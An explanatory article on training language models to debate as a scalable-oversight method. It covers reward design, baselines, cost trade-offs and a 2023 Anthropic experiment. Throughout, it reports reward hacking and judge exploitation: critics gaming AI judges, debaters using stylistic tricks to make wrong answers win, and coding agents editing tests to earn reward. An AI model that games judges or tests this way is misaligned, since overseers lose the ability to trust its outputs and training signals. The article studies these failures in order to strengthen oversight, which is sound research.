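# The cost of training language models as debaters with multi-agent reinforcement learning

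## How language models are trained to debate, and where the costs arise

Debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems whose work is too hard for the supervisor to check. Two language models argue over a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, decides which of them is right. The judge does not need to be able to answer the question alone, only to recognise which side's case survives the other side's objections. Researchers consider debate a method of *scalable oversight*, meaning supervision intended to stay accurate when AI systems know more than their supervisors.

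Debate addresses a problem with reinforcement learning, which developers use to adjust a language model after its initial training. The model produces an output, a person or another program scores it, and the training software changes the model's weights (its internal numerical settings) to make high-scoring outputs more likely. If the scorer makes predictable mistakes, the model tends to learn to exploit them, so its scores rise without it getting better at the task. This is called reward hacking or, where the scorer is a judge, judge exploitation. Debate adds an opponent that is rewarded for exposing such errors. This makes training more expensive because the opponent also has to generate text and, in most versions, be trained too.

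### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set out the basic game while working at OpenAI:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
5. Each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning, so one side's gain is the other's loss.

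"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge didn't need to know anything about passports beforehand. Debate relies on the empirical claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

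The theoretical case for debate uses complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. Suppose the judge's checking procedure, H, runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows only moderately with the size of the input. A judge working alone computes H(q) for a question q. A judge who checks one model's answer x can handle questions of the form "there is an x such that H(q, x) accepts". These questions form the class NP, which corresponds to ordinary reinforcement learning with a single model. If an opponent replies with y, the judge can handle questions of the form "there is an x such that for every y, H(q, x, y) accepts". Each extra turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount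 of memory.

That result assumes perfect play, which prompting a model to argue does not produce. This is one reason the 2018 proposal concerns training. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) note in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that the theory guarantees accurate supervision only once the debaters have converged in training. Irving and his co-authors also gave the more practical reason that a model's incentives are difficult to repair after training has fixed them.

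The model does not have to debate after training. Irving and colleagues point out that users can stop the game after step 2 and take the answer. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post by Brown-Cohen and Kenton about an experiment at Google DeepMind, describes the same plan, in which developers keep only the first debater's opening answer. The developer then bears the expense during training. Running debates between finished models instead adds a cost to every question and does not change the model.

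Training would proceed by self-play, in which a model plays against a copy of itself. In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, Irving compared this to how AI systems improved at chess and Go. Self-play gives each debater an equally strong opponent, which matters because a much stronger debater might tell lies that its opponent can't refute. It also provides a curriculum, because each side has to improve to keep beating the other. The 2018 paper did not test this on language models. In its one experiment, untrained debaters used a search procedure to choose single pixels from images of handwritten digits to reveal to the judge. The judge was right on 88.9% of images after seeing six pixels chosen by the debaters, compared with 59.4% after seeing six random ones.

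### One training step

In the DeepMind experiment, for example, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*).

A training step begins with sampling debates from the model. The model receives a problem and a prompt to act as the proposer. It reasons privately, then writes a visible solution. The same model, given a different prompt, then acts as the critic, reading the solution and writing a short critique. Each complete debate is called a rollout.

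Next the judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and votes on whether the final answer is correct. A single vote is noisy, so the software samples eight votes and averages them. The proposer's reward, r, is the fraction of votes that accept the answer, and the critic's reward is 1 − r. If six of the eight votes accept the answer, the proposer receives 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25.

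To assign credit to individual turns, the software picks one turn at random, keeps everything before it fixed, and samples several alternative responses. The debate then continues from each alternative to a verdict. Training raises the probability of responses that earned more reward than the others and lowers it for those that earned less. The proposer and critic share one set of weights, so updates for either role change the same model, while the judge's weights stay frozen.

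The cycle then repeats with a slightly changed proposer and critic. This is multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which two or more players learn at the same time, so each faces a changing opponent. A trick the proposer has found may stop working once the critic learns to point it out. The critic may also find tricks of its own.

One simpler arrangement uses a static critic, which follows a prompt but does not learn during the run, so only one player needs training. Another is direct preference optimization (DPO), which removes the live loop. Researchers first collect pairs of outputs, one better and one worse by the judge's score, and then train the model to prefer the better one. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), a New York University group, used a version of DPO in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* because it was easier to implement and tune.

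### The hidden-story test

An experiment on debate needs questions with known answers and a judge who is worse at answering them than the debaters. In 2023 and 2024 researchers usually created that gap by hiding a text from the judge. They took their questions from *QuALITY*, a reading-comprehension dataset by Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021). Its passages average about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and people who had read the whole passage wrote the multiple-choice questions. Annotators under tight time limits could answer only half of them, so skimming is not enough.

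Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested debate with human debaters. They used science fiction stories because general knowledge is almost no help with a question about an invented plot. Only the debaters could read the story, but they could show the judge short excerpts. One debater defended the correct answer and the other the most tempting wrong one. A small penalty for every extra round discouraged the judge from continuing until the debaters had revealed the entire story.

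In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), language models debated for three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument. Software checked each quotation against the source story and marked it as verified or unverified. Model judges were right 48% of the time when they saw only the question and the two answers, and 76% of the time with debate. Human judges' accuracy rose from 60% to 88%.

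In a transcript from Arnesen and colleagues, two debaters argue over whether a family in a story is travelling together to colonise new planets as missionaries or to make money. One debater quotes a character who looks forward to a "good-sized community", and the other quotes the grandfather boasting of a hundred million dollars. The judge, who hasn't read the story, has to work out which remark bears on the family's motive.

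The test is limited because the debaters have more information than the judge but need not reason any better, while supervisors of advanced AI will probably face gaps in both information and reasoning. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues extended the comparison to nine tasks. Debate beat an unaided judge on the tasks with a hidden text, but had a small advantage or none on the others.

The other limitation is that the experimenter assigns the sides, so one debater must always defend a falsehood. Irving and colleagues wanted debaters to choose their own positions in real use, partly to avoid training models to deceive. They did have a sensible reason for assigning a liar in their digit experiment: if honesty beats every available lie, a debater trained to play well should end up honest. But assigning sides leaves out of training the answer a model gives when nobody has told it what to argue, which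 is what a developer would most like to improve.

### Proposer and critic

Proposer and critic debates restore that choice. The proposer works out its own answer, and the critic attacks or assesses it, as in the mathematics example above. In some versions, the proposer then gives a rebuttal.

The incentives are still lopsided, because under the r and 1 − r rule the critic earns more whenever the judge rejects the solution, even a correct one. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept this and compare the critic to a lawyer who argues a case regardless of guilt or innocence. They reason that the critic's output never reaches a user, so a dishonest critique does no harm if the proposer's first answer still improves. This departs from the 2018 hope that both sides would end up telling the truth, and it makes the quality of the judge more important.

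### What to compare it with

Whether debate training is worth its cost depends heavily on the alternative. The experiments use five comparisons.

| Comparison | What happens | What it helps to isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | One model argues for an answer, with no opponent | The value of hearing the other side |
| RLAIF baseline | One model trains on an AI judge's verdicts, without a critic | The value of adding a critic |
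| Static critic | The proposer trains against a critic that only follows a prompt | The value of training the opponent |
| RLVR | One model trains on answers checked against a key | An approximate upper limit |
| Best-of-N | The model produces N outputs and the judge's favourite is kept; no weights change | How far selection can replace training |

RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and RLVR for reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. RLVR is not a rival to debate in practice, since a developer with an answer key would just use it. It is there to show how much room for improvement the task offers. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues express their gain as a share of that room:

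(debate accuracy − RLAIF accuracy) ÷ (RLVR accuracy − RLAIF accuracy)

Zero means that debate did no better than the single model, and one means that it did as well as training on the key.

Consultancy needs more caution because Michael and colleagues designed it as a worst case of training on human feedback, with the consultant assigned the wrong answer half the time. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes it a weak baseline. In their open version, where the consultant picks its own side, judges believed it about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. Training a model on such verdicts could reinforce its existing mistakes.

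Arnesen and colleagues built two tougher variants of consultancy. *Ensembled consultancy* runs a separate consultancy for each answer and combines the judge's scores. *Double consultancy* shows the judge both sets of speeches together, though neither speaker has seen the other's. The gap between double consultancy and debate gives an idea of how much the debaters' replies to each other contribute.

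Khan and colleagues got their 76% result with best-of-N, sampling 16 arguments at a time from GPT-4-Turbo and keeping the most persuasive. The Quanta article describes these debaters as trained to be persuasive, but best-of-N does not train the model. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate training, uses best-of-N as a cheap preview of what reinforcement learning might do. The group acknowledges that the method cannot show whether a habit learned on one question, such as a trick that works on the judge, carries over to others.

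### Two measures that can disagree

Judge accuracy is how often the judge picks the correct answer after reading the arguments. In debate, researchers usually measure it with two copies of the same model. In consultancy, they average over cases where the consultant defends the right answer and cases where it defends the wrong one, so a judge who always believes the consultant scores 50%. Proposer accuracy is how often the trained model's own answer is correct.

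In a hypothetical set of 100 mathematics problems, the proposer solves 60 before training. The judge accepts 55 of the correct answers and rejects 35 of the 40 wrong ones, so it is right 90 times. After training, the proposer solves 80, but the critic has learned to criticize every answer convincingly, whether or not it is correct. The judge now rejects all 20 wrong answers but also 30 correct ones, so it is right only 70 times. Judge accuracy has fallen by 20 points even though proposer accuracy has risen by 20.

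The proposer can still learn from this damaged judge, because its correct answers win 50 times out of 80 and its wrong ones never win. But the critic may eventually get every answer rejected, and the reward would then carry no information.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues track the judge with a related statistic, the Matthews correlation coefficient, because plain accuracy can flatter a judge when most answers are correct. Let TP and FN be the correct answers that the judge accepts and rejects, and TN and FP the wrong answers that it rejects and accepts. The coefficient is

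(TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

It equals 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one who guesses. In the invented case it drops from 0.79 to 0.50.

### Where the costs arise

**Compute** is used in three ways. The models generate tokens, including private reasoning that the judge never sees. Training then updates the weights using some of those tokens. The judge must evaluate a transcript longer than a lone solution, often several times per rollout. Debate also splits the training effort. In the DeepMind experiment, about half of each batch trained the critic, whose critiques are discarded at deployment.

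**Stability** covers runs that fail, runs that developers must slow down to keep from failing, and the restrictions that keep the game balanced. Irving and colleagues warned in 2018 that two debaters could learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because neither tells them anymore, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small models on QuALITY in a variant of debate where one player breaks a claim into parts and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true. The players settled into degenerate strategies, so the run used up compute without producing reliable reasoning. Restrictions can also block useful criticism. For example, a word limit that stops a critic from overwhelming the judge may prevent it from explaining a subtle error.

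**Engineering effort** includes people's time, data and software. Somebody has to write prompts and rules for each role, find problems that are neither too easy nor too hard, and perhaps collect human verdicts to train the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues list added software complexity as a drawback of their method, and say debate makes reinforcement learning harder in general.

Reducing one of these costs can increase another. Smaller weight updates, for instance, may stabilize a run, but the run then needs more steps and more compute. Irving and colleagues also worried that a model might use some of its capacity to learn debating and end up weaker at the task itself. This would lower proposer accuracy, so it counts as a reduction in the gains rather than as a separate cost.

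Few projects have measured any of this. When Arnesen and colleagues published in 2024, they knew of only one earlier attempt to train debaters for oversight, at Anthropic in 2023. The 2026 DeepMind paper lists only those two projects as prior work, along with one concurrent experiment from 2026. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) also names only a handful. Both early projects used two-answer QuALITY questions with assigned sides, so neither could measure proposer accuracy, and the evidence on it from trained debaters starts in 2026.

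## Three views on whether the training is worth its cost

Few projects have measured these costs, so researchers can draw quite different conclusions from the same handful of experiments. Some expect the benefits of a trained opponent to justify the cost. Other findings suggest that a critic that only follows a prompt does nearly as well. A more basic doubt is whether training two players together produces honest debate at all. If it doesn't, making the training cheaper wouldn't help much.

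### View one: a trained opponent gives what a single model cannot

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind make the fullest case for training an opponent. Arnesen and colleagues add the expectation that the benefit will grow with the debaters' skill. Put together, the argument runs:

1. Many important tasks have no answer key, so developers will need AI judges to supply the rewards.
2. A model that trains hard enough against a fixed judge will learn to exploit the judge's errors.
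3. An opponent that earns reward by exposing errors makes this exploitation less profitable, and it doesn't need an answer key either.
4. The opponent must keep learning, or the proposer will eventually get past it.
5. Stronger models make stronger opponents, so the protection should keep pace with the models that need it.

Conclusion: where answers are hard to check, training an opponent achieves something that training one model can't, and this is worth the expense.

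The first premise applies not only to obviously subjective tasks, such as judging prose, but also to tasks like coding, where an agent's work may pass every test and still be hard to maintain. Kenton and colleagues also point out that a single attempt at a long task can contain millions of tokens, far more than a person could read in time to supply a training reward. They expect developers to use current models as judges for the next generation, while people design the rules and audit the results.

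They offer the second premise as a hypothesis, although every single-model setup they tried ended in judge exploitation. If it is true, a method that holds its peak accuracy is worth more than the difference between the two methods' peaks suggests, because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy has peaked and may keep training while it falls. Giving the single model the same extra compute might not help, because further training could make it worse.

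Kenton and colleagues see greater accuracy as one benefit of debate, but their main reason for using it is to prevent models from learning a general habit of getting results by any means. A coding agent may learn this habit if it earns reward by editing the tests it should have passed. The researchers' experiment used competition mathematics and did not test whether debate stops such habits from spreading.

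There is little evidence for the fourth premise. In preliminary runs, frozen critics did no better than the RLAIF baseline, so Kenton and colleagues called it essential to train the critic alongside the proposer.

The fifth premise is the least secure. Arnesen and colleagues say it holds only if models get better at refuting arguments as they get better at making them. In their experiment, judge accuracy rose with debating skill, but they found little evidence that rebuttals influenced the judge.

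The judge may also limit the benefit. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, but results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop just short of statistical significance. The debaters had no debate training, so the experiment doesn't show how trained debaters would have done, but it is a reason for caution about relying on AI judges.

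### View two: an untrained critic gives most of the benefit

No research group has argued for this view outright. It combines findings from Arcadia Alignment with those that Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) reported in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. Both groups leave the value of training open. The argument is:

1. An opponent improves the proposer's training only by making the judge's verdicts more informative.
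2. The judge gets most of this help from seeing a second side, or from reading one independent critique.
3. A capable model can write that critique when prompted, with no training as a critic.
4. Making the critic better at winning adds little to the proposer's accuracy.
5. Training the critic uses compute, makes the run harder to keep stable and takes engineering work.

Conclusion: developers should use a prompted critic and save the cost of training an opponent.

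One reason to accept a fairly modest critic, according to Arcadia Alignment, is that the proposer can improve even if judge accuracy doesn't, as long as the verdicts favour correct solutions on average.

Two kinds of experiment support the second premise. Elasky and colleagues found that one critique gave most of debate's benefit and that later rebuttals added almost nothing. In the New York University experiment by Arnesen and colleagues, double consultancy, which has no replies, performed nearly as well as full debate. Their results therefore support this view as well as the case for training an opponent.

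Elasky and colleagues consider the training worth its cost only under two conditions. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judge must also check the critique's claims, but some judges simply summarized them as if they were true. Developers can test for both conditions cheaply before paying for a training run.

The conclusion leaves open whether to train the proposer. One option is to train it against a static critic, which saves only the cost of training the opponent. Another is to use best-of-N, with a critic helping the judge choose among the samples. This replaces the cost of training with a cost for every question, which might be cheaper for a model that answers a few thousand difficult questions but probably not for one with millions of users.

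Neither group claims to have settled the question. Elasky and colleagues measured how well judges label answers but did not train a model on those labels. They note that speeches that leave the verdict unchanged could still be useful in training, for example by giving the model more varied material to learn from. Arcadia Alignment calls its results on optimizing the critic inconclusive and suggests that a stronger critic might matter on harder questions, or once the proposer has begun to exploit the prompted critic.

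This view conflicts with the case for a trained opponent over the second possibility. A frozen judge and a frozen critic together are still a fixed source of reward. If Kenton and colleagues are right about fixed sources, a proposer that trains for long enough will learn to exploit the pair. Picking the best of ten or twenty samples may be too little optimization to reveal the problem.

Arnesen and colleagues also suggest that competing arguments discourage debaters from learning to exploit the judge. An experiment that only changes what the judge reads after training would miss that effect. On the other hand, a static critic only has to remain useful for as long as the developer wants to train.

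### View three: training may not reach honest play

Guan and Hou direct their criticism at a step that the other two views largely take for granted. Their argument can be put this way:

1. The theoretical guarantees describe an equilibrium, a state in which neither player can do better by changing its own strategy.
2. A proof that honest play is an equilibrium does not show that training will reach it.
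3. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model in small steps, using noisy rewards, while its opponent is changing too.
4. When Guan and Hou trained two players with rewards modelled on the theory, the players did not learn to debate honestly or well.

Until researchers know how to reach the honest equilibrium, the cost of training is secondary, because the developer may not get the result the theory predicts, however much it spends.

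One paper tested prover–estimator debate and found that equilibrium incentives "do not reliably translate into learnable equilibria". In this kind of debate, the prover splits a claim into parts and the estimator gives the probability that each part is true. The theory requires the estimator's probabilities to match how often such claims are true. It also requires a prover that can find the estimator's mistakes, and a reliable check on the final, simplest claim.

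Failures in these parts make one another worse. If the prover produces incoherent subclaims, the final check becomes less reliable, so the estimator learns from bad labels and the prover gets little useful information about where the estimator is wrong.

The first three premises are hard to dispute, so the conclusion depends on how far the fourth generalizes. Guan and Hou describe the failures as structural, not merely a matter of scale. But they also say that their results don't refute prover–estimator debate and that small models, limited compute and shallow debates probably contributed. We can't tell from an experiment at that scale whether larger models would fail in the same way.

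The Google DeepMind run shows that training two players can improve a proposer. But the critic learned to exploit the judge until the researchers limited the length of its critiques, and Kenton and colleagues expect such exploitation by default. This makes the milder version of the worry, that two-player training works only with restrictions the theory doesn't provide, easier to defend than the strong version.

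Theorists have tried to make the honest strategy easier to learn. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol in which honesty is a *dominant strategy*, meaning the best choice whatever the opponent does. Prover–estimator debate has a weaker guarantee, called a Stackelberg equilibrium. Every dishonest strategy has a winning reply, but the right reply may depend on that strategy in complicated ways. A learner would have to keep finding new replies as its opponent changed, which a dominant strategy makes unnecessary.

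In their example, a claim is true if most of the published papers on a subject support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, and Alice says that 66 of them support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one-in-four chance of catching an error.

Alice might instead say that exactly 50 papers support the claim. One error would then overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The protocol lets Bob win by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors.

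The paper measures this sensitivity with a number, ρ, which is 4 in the example with 66 papers. If a debate goes through d levels of subclaims, Bob catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρ^d. The number of debates needed to make detection nearly certain is proportional to ρ^d × log n, where n is the size of the problem. With ρ = 4 and three levels, ρ^d is 64. If there were 99 subclaims at each level, checking every one would mean examining 99³, or 970,299.

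Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it can only query human judgment as a black box. So even if the new design solves the stability problem, the number of judgments still grows quickly with the depth of the debate.

They expect training towards a dominant strategy to be much more stable in practice. Their proofs show that honesty wins, but not that a language model will learn to be honest. A model could still fail to discover the honest strategy, or find a way to fool a judge who is less reliable than the one in the proof.

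### A test for "worth the cost"

People with different views could still accept the same test, that training is worth its cost if the extra gain is worth the extra expense and no cheaper method gives the same gain. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael makes the more general point that debate needs a baseline. A developer deciding whether to pay for the training needs to compare debate with every serious alternative, including doing nothing.

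Let A be the accuracy of the proposer's answers, C the total cost of a method, and v the value to the developer of one more percentage point of accuracy. Debate training passes if, for every alternative,

v × (A_debate − A_alternative) > C_debate − C_alternative

If a cheaper method is just as accurate, the left side is zero and the right side is positive, so debate fails.

In an invented example, debate training reaches 77% accuracy at a cost of $220,000, and each percentage point is worth $20,000 to the developer.

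| Alternative | Its accuracy | Its cost | Value of debate's extra accuracy | Debate's extra cost | Is debate worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 60% | $0 | $340,000 | $220,000 | Yes |
| RLAIF baseline | 70% | $100,000 | $140,000 | $120,000 | Yes |
| Static critic | 75% | $140,000 | $40,000 | $80,000 | No |

The developer should choose the static critic, because debate adds only two points for another $80,000. A paper that compared debate only with the RLAIF baseline could still correctly report that debate was worth the money.

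Small changes in the assumptions can reverse this conclusion. If the proposer learns to exploit the static critic and its accuracy falls to 71%, debate's advantage grows to six points, worth $120,000, and debate becomes the best choice. Debate is also the best choice if each point is worth more than $40,000, as it might be where mistakes are very expensive.

Instability, by contrast, weakens the case for debate. Suppose that one debate run in four fails, that failures are obvious, and that the developer repeats the run until one succeeds. The expected cost is then $220,000 ÷ 0.75, or about $293,000. If the other methods never fail, this makes debate lose even to the RLAIF baseline. A failure rate of just over 8% would be enough to produce the same result.

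The comparison makes sense only if A is proposer accuracy for every method, since judge accuracy isn't a substitute for it. The developer also has to put a value on anything accuracy doesn't measure, such as a lower risk that the model learns to cheat.

### The questions that divide the views

Five questions decide which version of the example real training resembles:

1. **How large is the gain?** The answer depends on the baseline, and on whether researchers count only the peak or also how long the model stays there. Supporters of trained opponents also need the gain to carry over from mathematics and reading comprehension to tasks without an answer key.
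2. **How much more compute does it take?** Extra training steps could cost more than the longer transcripts. A fair comparison would also show what the single model does with the same budget, since it might improve, level off or get worse.
3. **How often does training go wrong, and can the developer tell?** A visible failure costs another run. A hidden one could put a worse model into use, and the lack of an answer key makes hidden failures more likely in exactly the tasks that debate is intended for.
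4. **Does the engineering work have to be repeated?** Writing prompts and finding a suitable word limit is a modest expense if the same settings work for later models. It is a much larger one if every new model or task needs its own. Guan and Hou propose making the final check reliable and training the estimator separately before the two players learn together, which would add several stages to the work.
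5. **Can a cheaper method match it?** The most useful experiment would train the same proposer twice, with the same judge and total compute, once against a static critic and once against a critic that learns. Both runs would have to continue long enough for the proposer to start exploiting the static critic, if it is going to. Best-of-N can't settle this, because it involves no learning.

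## Whether training the debaters or the judge raised accuracy in 2023

The earliest evidence on how much debate training improves accuracy comes from *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023), which reports an experiment that trained debaters and a judge at the same time. Over 50 training steps, judge accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. Most of that rise seems to come from training the judge with an answer key rather than from the debaters' self-play.

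### Two arguments and no replies

The debaters and the judge all started from fine-tuned versions of Claude 2, which Anthropic released in 2023. The questions came from QuALITY, with the answer choices reduced from four to two, and only the debaters could read the passage. Radhakrishnan trained on 1,586 questions and kept a random 500 for validation. On every question the same model wrote one argument for each answer, so half of its arguments defended a wrong answer.

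Each debater wrote a single opening statement and tried to anticipate objections, without responding to the other's argument, because Claude models had failed to engage with their opponents in earlier attempts at Anthropic. The judge therefore saw much the same thing as in the double consultancy that Arnesen and colleagues tested later. The training differed, because these debaters earned their reward from a judge who also saw a rival argument.

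Software checked each quotation, as it later did for Khan and colleagues, and the check was strict enough to hurt honest arguments. In one published transcript, the question is where a character named Dan takes Blote, who is looking for a time machine. The choices are a time machine factory and a prison, and the prison is correct because that is "where they do time". The argument for the prison quoted that line, but the quotation failed the check, so the judge was told not to trust the best evidence for the right answer. The argument for the factory had verified quotations about a firm called Time, Incorporated. The strongest debater in the experiment wrote both arguments.

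The judge also had to pick a side in every debate. Anthropic's wider plan allowed a judge to leave a debate undecided if neither side was convincing, but Radhakrishnan dropped this option for simplicity. The accuracy figures therefore include cases where the judge was more or less guessing.

### How the reward worked

The reward came from the judge's *logits*, the raw scores that a language model gives to each possible next token before it converts them into probabilities. The judge had to answer with the letter A or B. If z_A and z_B are its logits for the two letters, the rewards are

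reward for debater A = z_A − z_B

reward for debater B = z_B − z_A

The two rewards always add up to zero. In an invented example, B is the correct answer but the judge finds A's argument more convincing, with z_A = 2.1 and z_B = 0.7. The difference is 1.4, so the judge gives A a probability of about 80%. Debater A receives +1.4 and debater B receives −1.4. Training then makes the model more likely to write arguments like A's and less likely to write ones like B's, even though A is wrong, because the answer key doesn't affect this step.

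On some fraction of the questions, the software also used the answer key to give the judge a supervised update, training it to predict the correct letter from the question and the two arguments. In the example, the judge gave the correct answer, B, a probability of only 20%, so the update raises that probability. Suppose that after many such updates the judge scores the same two arguments at z_A = 0.9 and z_B = 1.5. It now gives B a probability of about 65%, and A's argument earns a reward of −0.6 instead of +1.4. Training the judge therefore changes what the debaters learn as well as how well the judge decides.

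A difference in logits has no upper limit, so a debater keeps gaining reward by making an already convinced judge more certain. Moving the judge from 98% to 99% certainty adds about 0.7 to the reward, almost as much as moving it from 80% to 90%. Arnesen and colleagues later compared several reward formulas and found that debaters trained on the judge's plain probability narrowly beat those trained on logits.

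Radhakrishnan's first runs rewarded debaters for persuading the judge and added a second reward from a preference model, which predicts how much people will like a text. Runs without the second reward gave similar results, so rewarding persuasion alone was enough.

### The debaters became more persuasive

Radhakrishnan measured debating skill by having different versions of the debater argue against each other and converting the results into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Both training and best-of-N sampling raised the ratings. The gains added together, so best-of-N sampling still improved the debater after 50 steps of reinforcement learning.

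Bowman (2023) put the overall improvement at 100 Elo points in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about the research programme at Anthropic and New York University. By the standard Elo formula, that is a modest lead, with the stronger debater winning about 64% of its debates. It shows only that the arguments were more persuasive to the judge. For best-of-N, the result is nearly circular, because the same judge chose the arguments and then picked the winners. Radhakrishnan agreed that this part of the result was mainly a sanity check.

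Some signs suggest that the arguments improved in substance too. Radhakrishnan read about 30 debates without knowing which version of the model had written them, and thought the debater was learning to find the best evidence for its side. The amount of quoted text stayed roughly constant, so the debaters weren't winning by showing the judge more of the story.

### The judge became more accurate

Radhakrishnan compared the judge with a "blind" judge that saw the question and the two answers but no arguments. The blind judge trained on the same questions with the same answer key.

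| Training step | Judge who reads the arguments | Blind judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% | 5.9 points |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% | 8.7 points |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% | 10.7 points |

The blind judge did better than the 50% expected from guessing, probably because the wording of some questions gives the answer away or because Claude 2 already knew some of the stories. But it didn't improve on the validation questions. If the main judge had merely learned which kinds of answer tend to be right, the blind judge should have learned that too, so any gain the main judge made depended on seeing the arguments.

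The rise of 4.6 points equals 23 questions out of 500. A single accuracy score near 75% on 500 questions has a margin of error of almost 4 points either way. Comparing the judge on the same questions at each step is more precise, but the published table has no error bars.

Another possible weakness is that the judge may have seen parts of the validation stories during training. The 1,586 and 500 questions add up to 2,086, exactly the size of the development portion of QuALITY, which Pang and colleagues drew from 115 articles. If Radhakrishnan used that portion and split it at random by question, nearly every story had questions in both sets, and the judge would have trained on quotations from the validation stories. Arnesen and colleagues avoided this problem by removing test questions that shared a story with their training transcripts. The effect on the Anthropic result may be small, but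 the comparison with the blind judge can't rule it out because that judge never saw any quotations.

### Why the debaters don't get the credit

During the run, the debaters learned to persuade and the judge learned from correct answers. A rise in accuracy between the start and the end could therefore come from training the debaters, training the judge, or both.

The gain appears to have come from training the judge. Each row of Radhakrishnan's table covers one version of the judge and averages over all versions of the debater, from the untrained one to the most heavily optimized. Only the judge differs between rows, so the 4.6 points measure how much better the trained judge was at evaluating a fixed mixture of arguments.

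To isolate the effect of the debaters' training, Radhakrishnan also plotted accuracy for weak and strong debaters while holding the judge fixed, always matching debaters of equal strength. Accuracy did not rise strongly as both sides improved, as supporters of debate training hope it will, even with the most trained judge.

Training the debaters could still have helped indirectly, because the judge might have learned less from an untrained model's weaker arguments than from arguments that improved throughout the run. Checking this would require a second judge, trained for the same number of steps on arguments from an untrained debater. Arnesen and colleagues provide a partial substitute for this test. Before training their own debaters, they fine-tuned a judge on existing debate and consultancy transcripts and its accuracy rose, so training a judge can raise accuracy without any self-play.

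It is also unclear what the judge learned. In early runs with an untrained judge, the debater picked up stylistic habits that the judge favored. For example, it began arguments for wrong answers by admitting that the right answer might look correct at first glance. This simple form of judge exploitation stopped being a problem once Radhakrishnan trained the judge in parallel. The judge may have become better at weighing evidence. But if the debater used such phrases mostly when defending wrong answers, a judge with access to the answer key could also learn to treat them as a sign of a wrong answer. That would raise its accuracy against this debater but might not help against another.

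The trained judge became harder to mislead in one respect. When Radhakrishnan matched debaters of unequal strength, accuracy depended heavily on whether the stronger one had the correct answer. The judge from step 50 was still affected by this, but less than earlier versions were. The effect of unequal strength lends some support to self-play, which keeps the two sides equal, but its reduction by step 50 is another improvement in the judge.

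### Two readings of the same result

Bowman presented the experiment as encouraging, arguing that the "multi-agent game" was making the judge better at finding the truth even as the debater defending the wrong answer became more effective. Arnesen and colleagues, however, cited the same work as failing to show that training debaters significantly increased judge accuracy.

The two statements are compatible. Bowman was describing the whole system, in which judge and debaters trained together, and that system did improve. Arnesen and colleagues wanted to know whether more skilful debaters lead to more accurate verdicts. Their narrower question matters more for cost, because reinforcement learning on the debaters was the expensive part. Radhakrishnan ran cheaper tests beforehand to reduce the risk of wasting that training. If the judge's supervised training produced the gain, a developer might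 have got most of it by prompting a model for arguments and fine-tuning the judge on them.

Training the judge is cheaper, but it requires questions with known answers. Bowman planned to train judges thoroughly in subjects where people can check the answers, then use them in harder subjects where people can't. He called it a big open question whether a judge's skill would carry over. The 2023 experiment couldn't address this because it trained and tested the judge on the same kind of question.

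Radhakrishnan also did not train a single advocate for comparison. The blind judge shows how much the arguments helped compared with no arguments, but not whether a model trained to argue one side without an opponent would have helped as much. The programme did compare debate with a single advocate, called consultancy, but with people in every role. Bowman reported that human judges in the study by Michael and colleagues reached 84% accuracy with debate, about 10 points better than with consultancy, and that the debates were only 68% as long. Those debaters were mostly members of a university debating team who took part over several months, and they could answer each other, which the Claude 2 debaters could not, so their results are weak evidence of what reinforcement learning adds to a model.

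### Radhakrishnan's explanation

Radhakrishnan thought the limited capability of the models of the time was the more likely reason that accuracy did not rise with debating skill, and he did not think the result should count heavily against debate. If debaters can't yet find the decisive evidence in a story, becoming more persuasive won't help the judge much.

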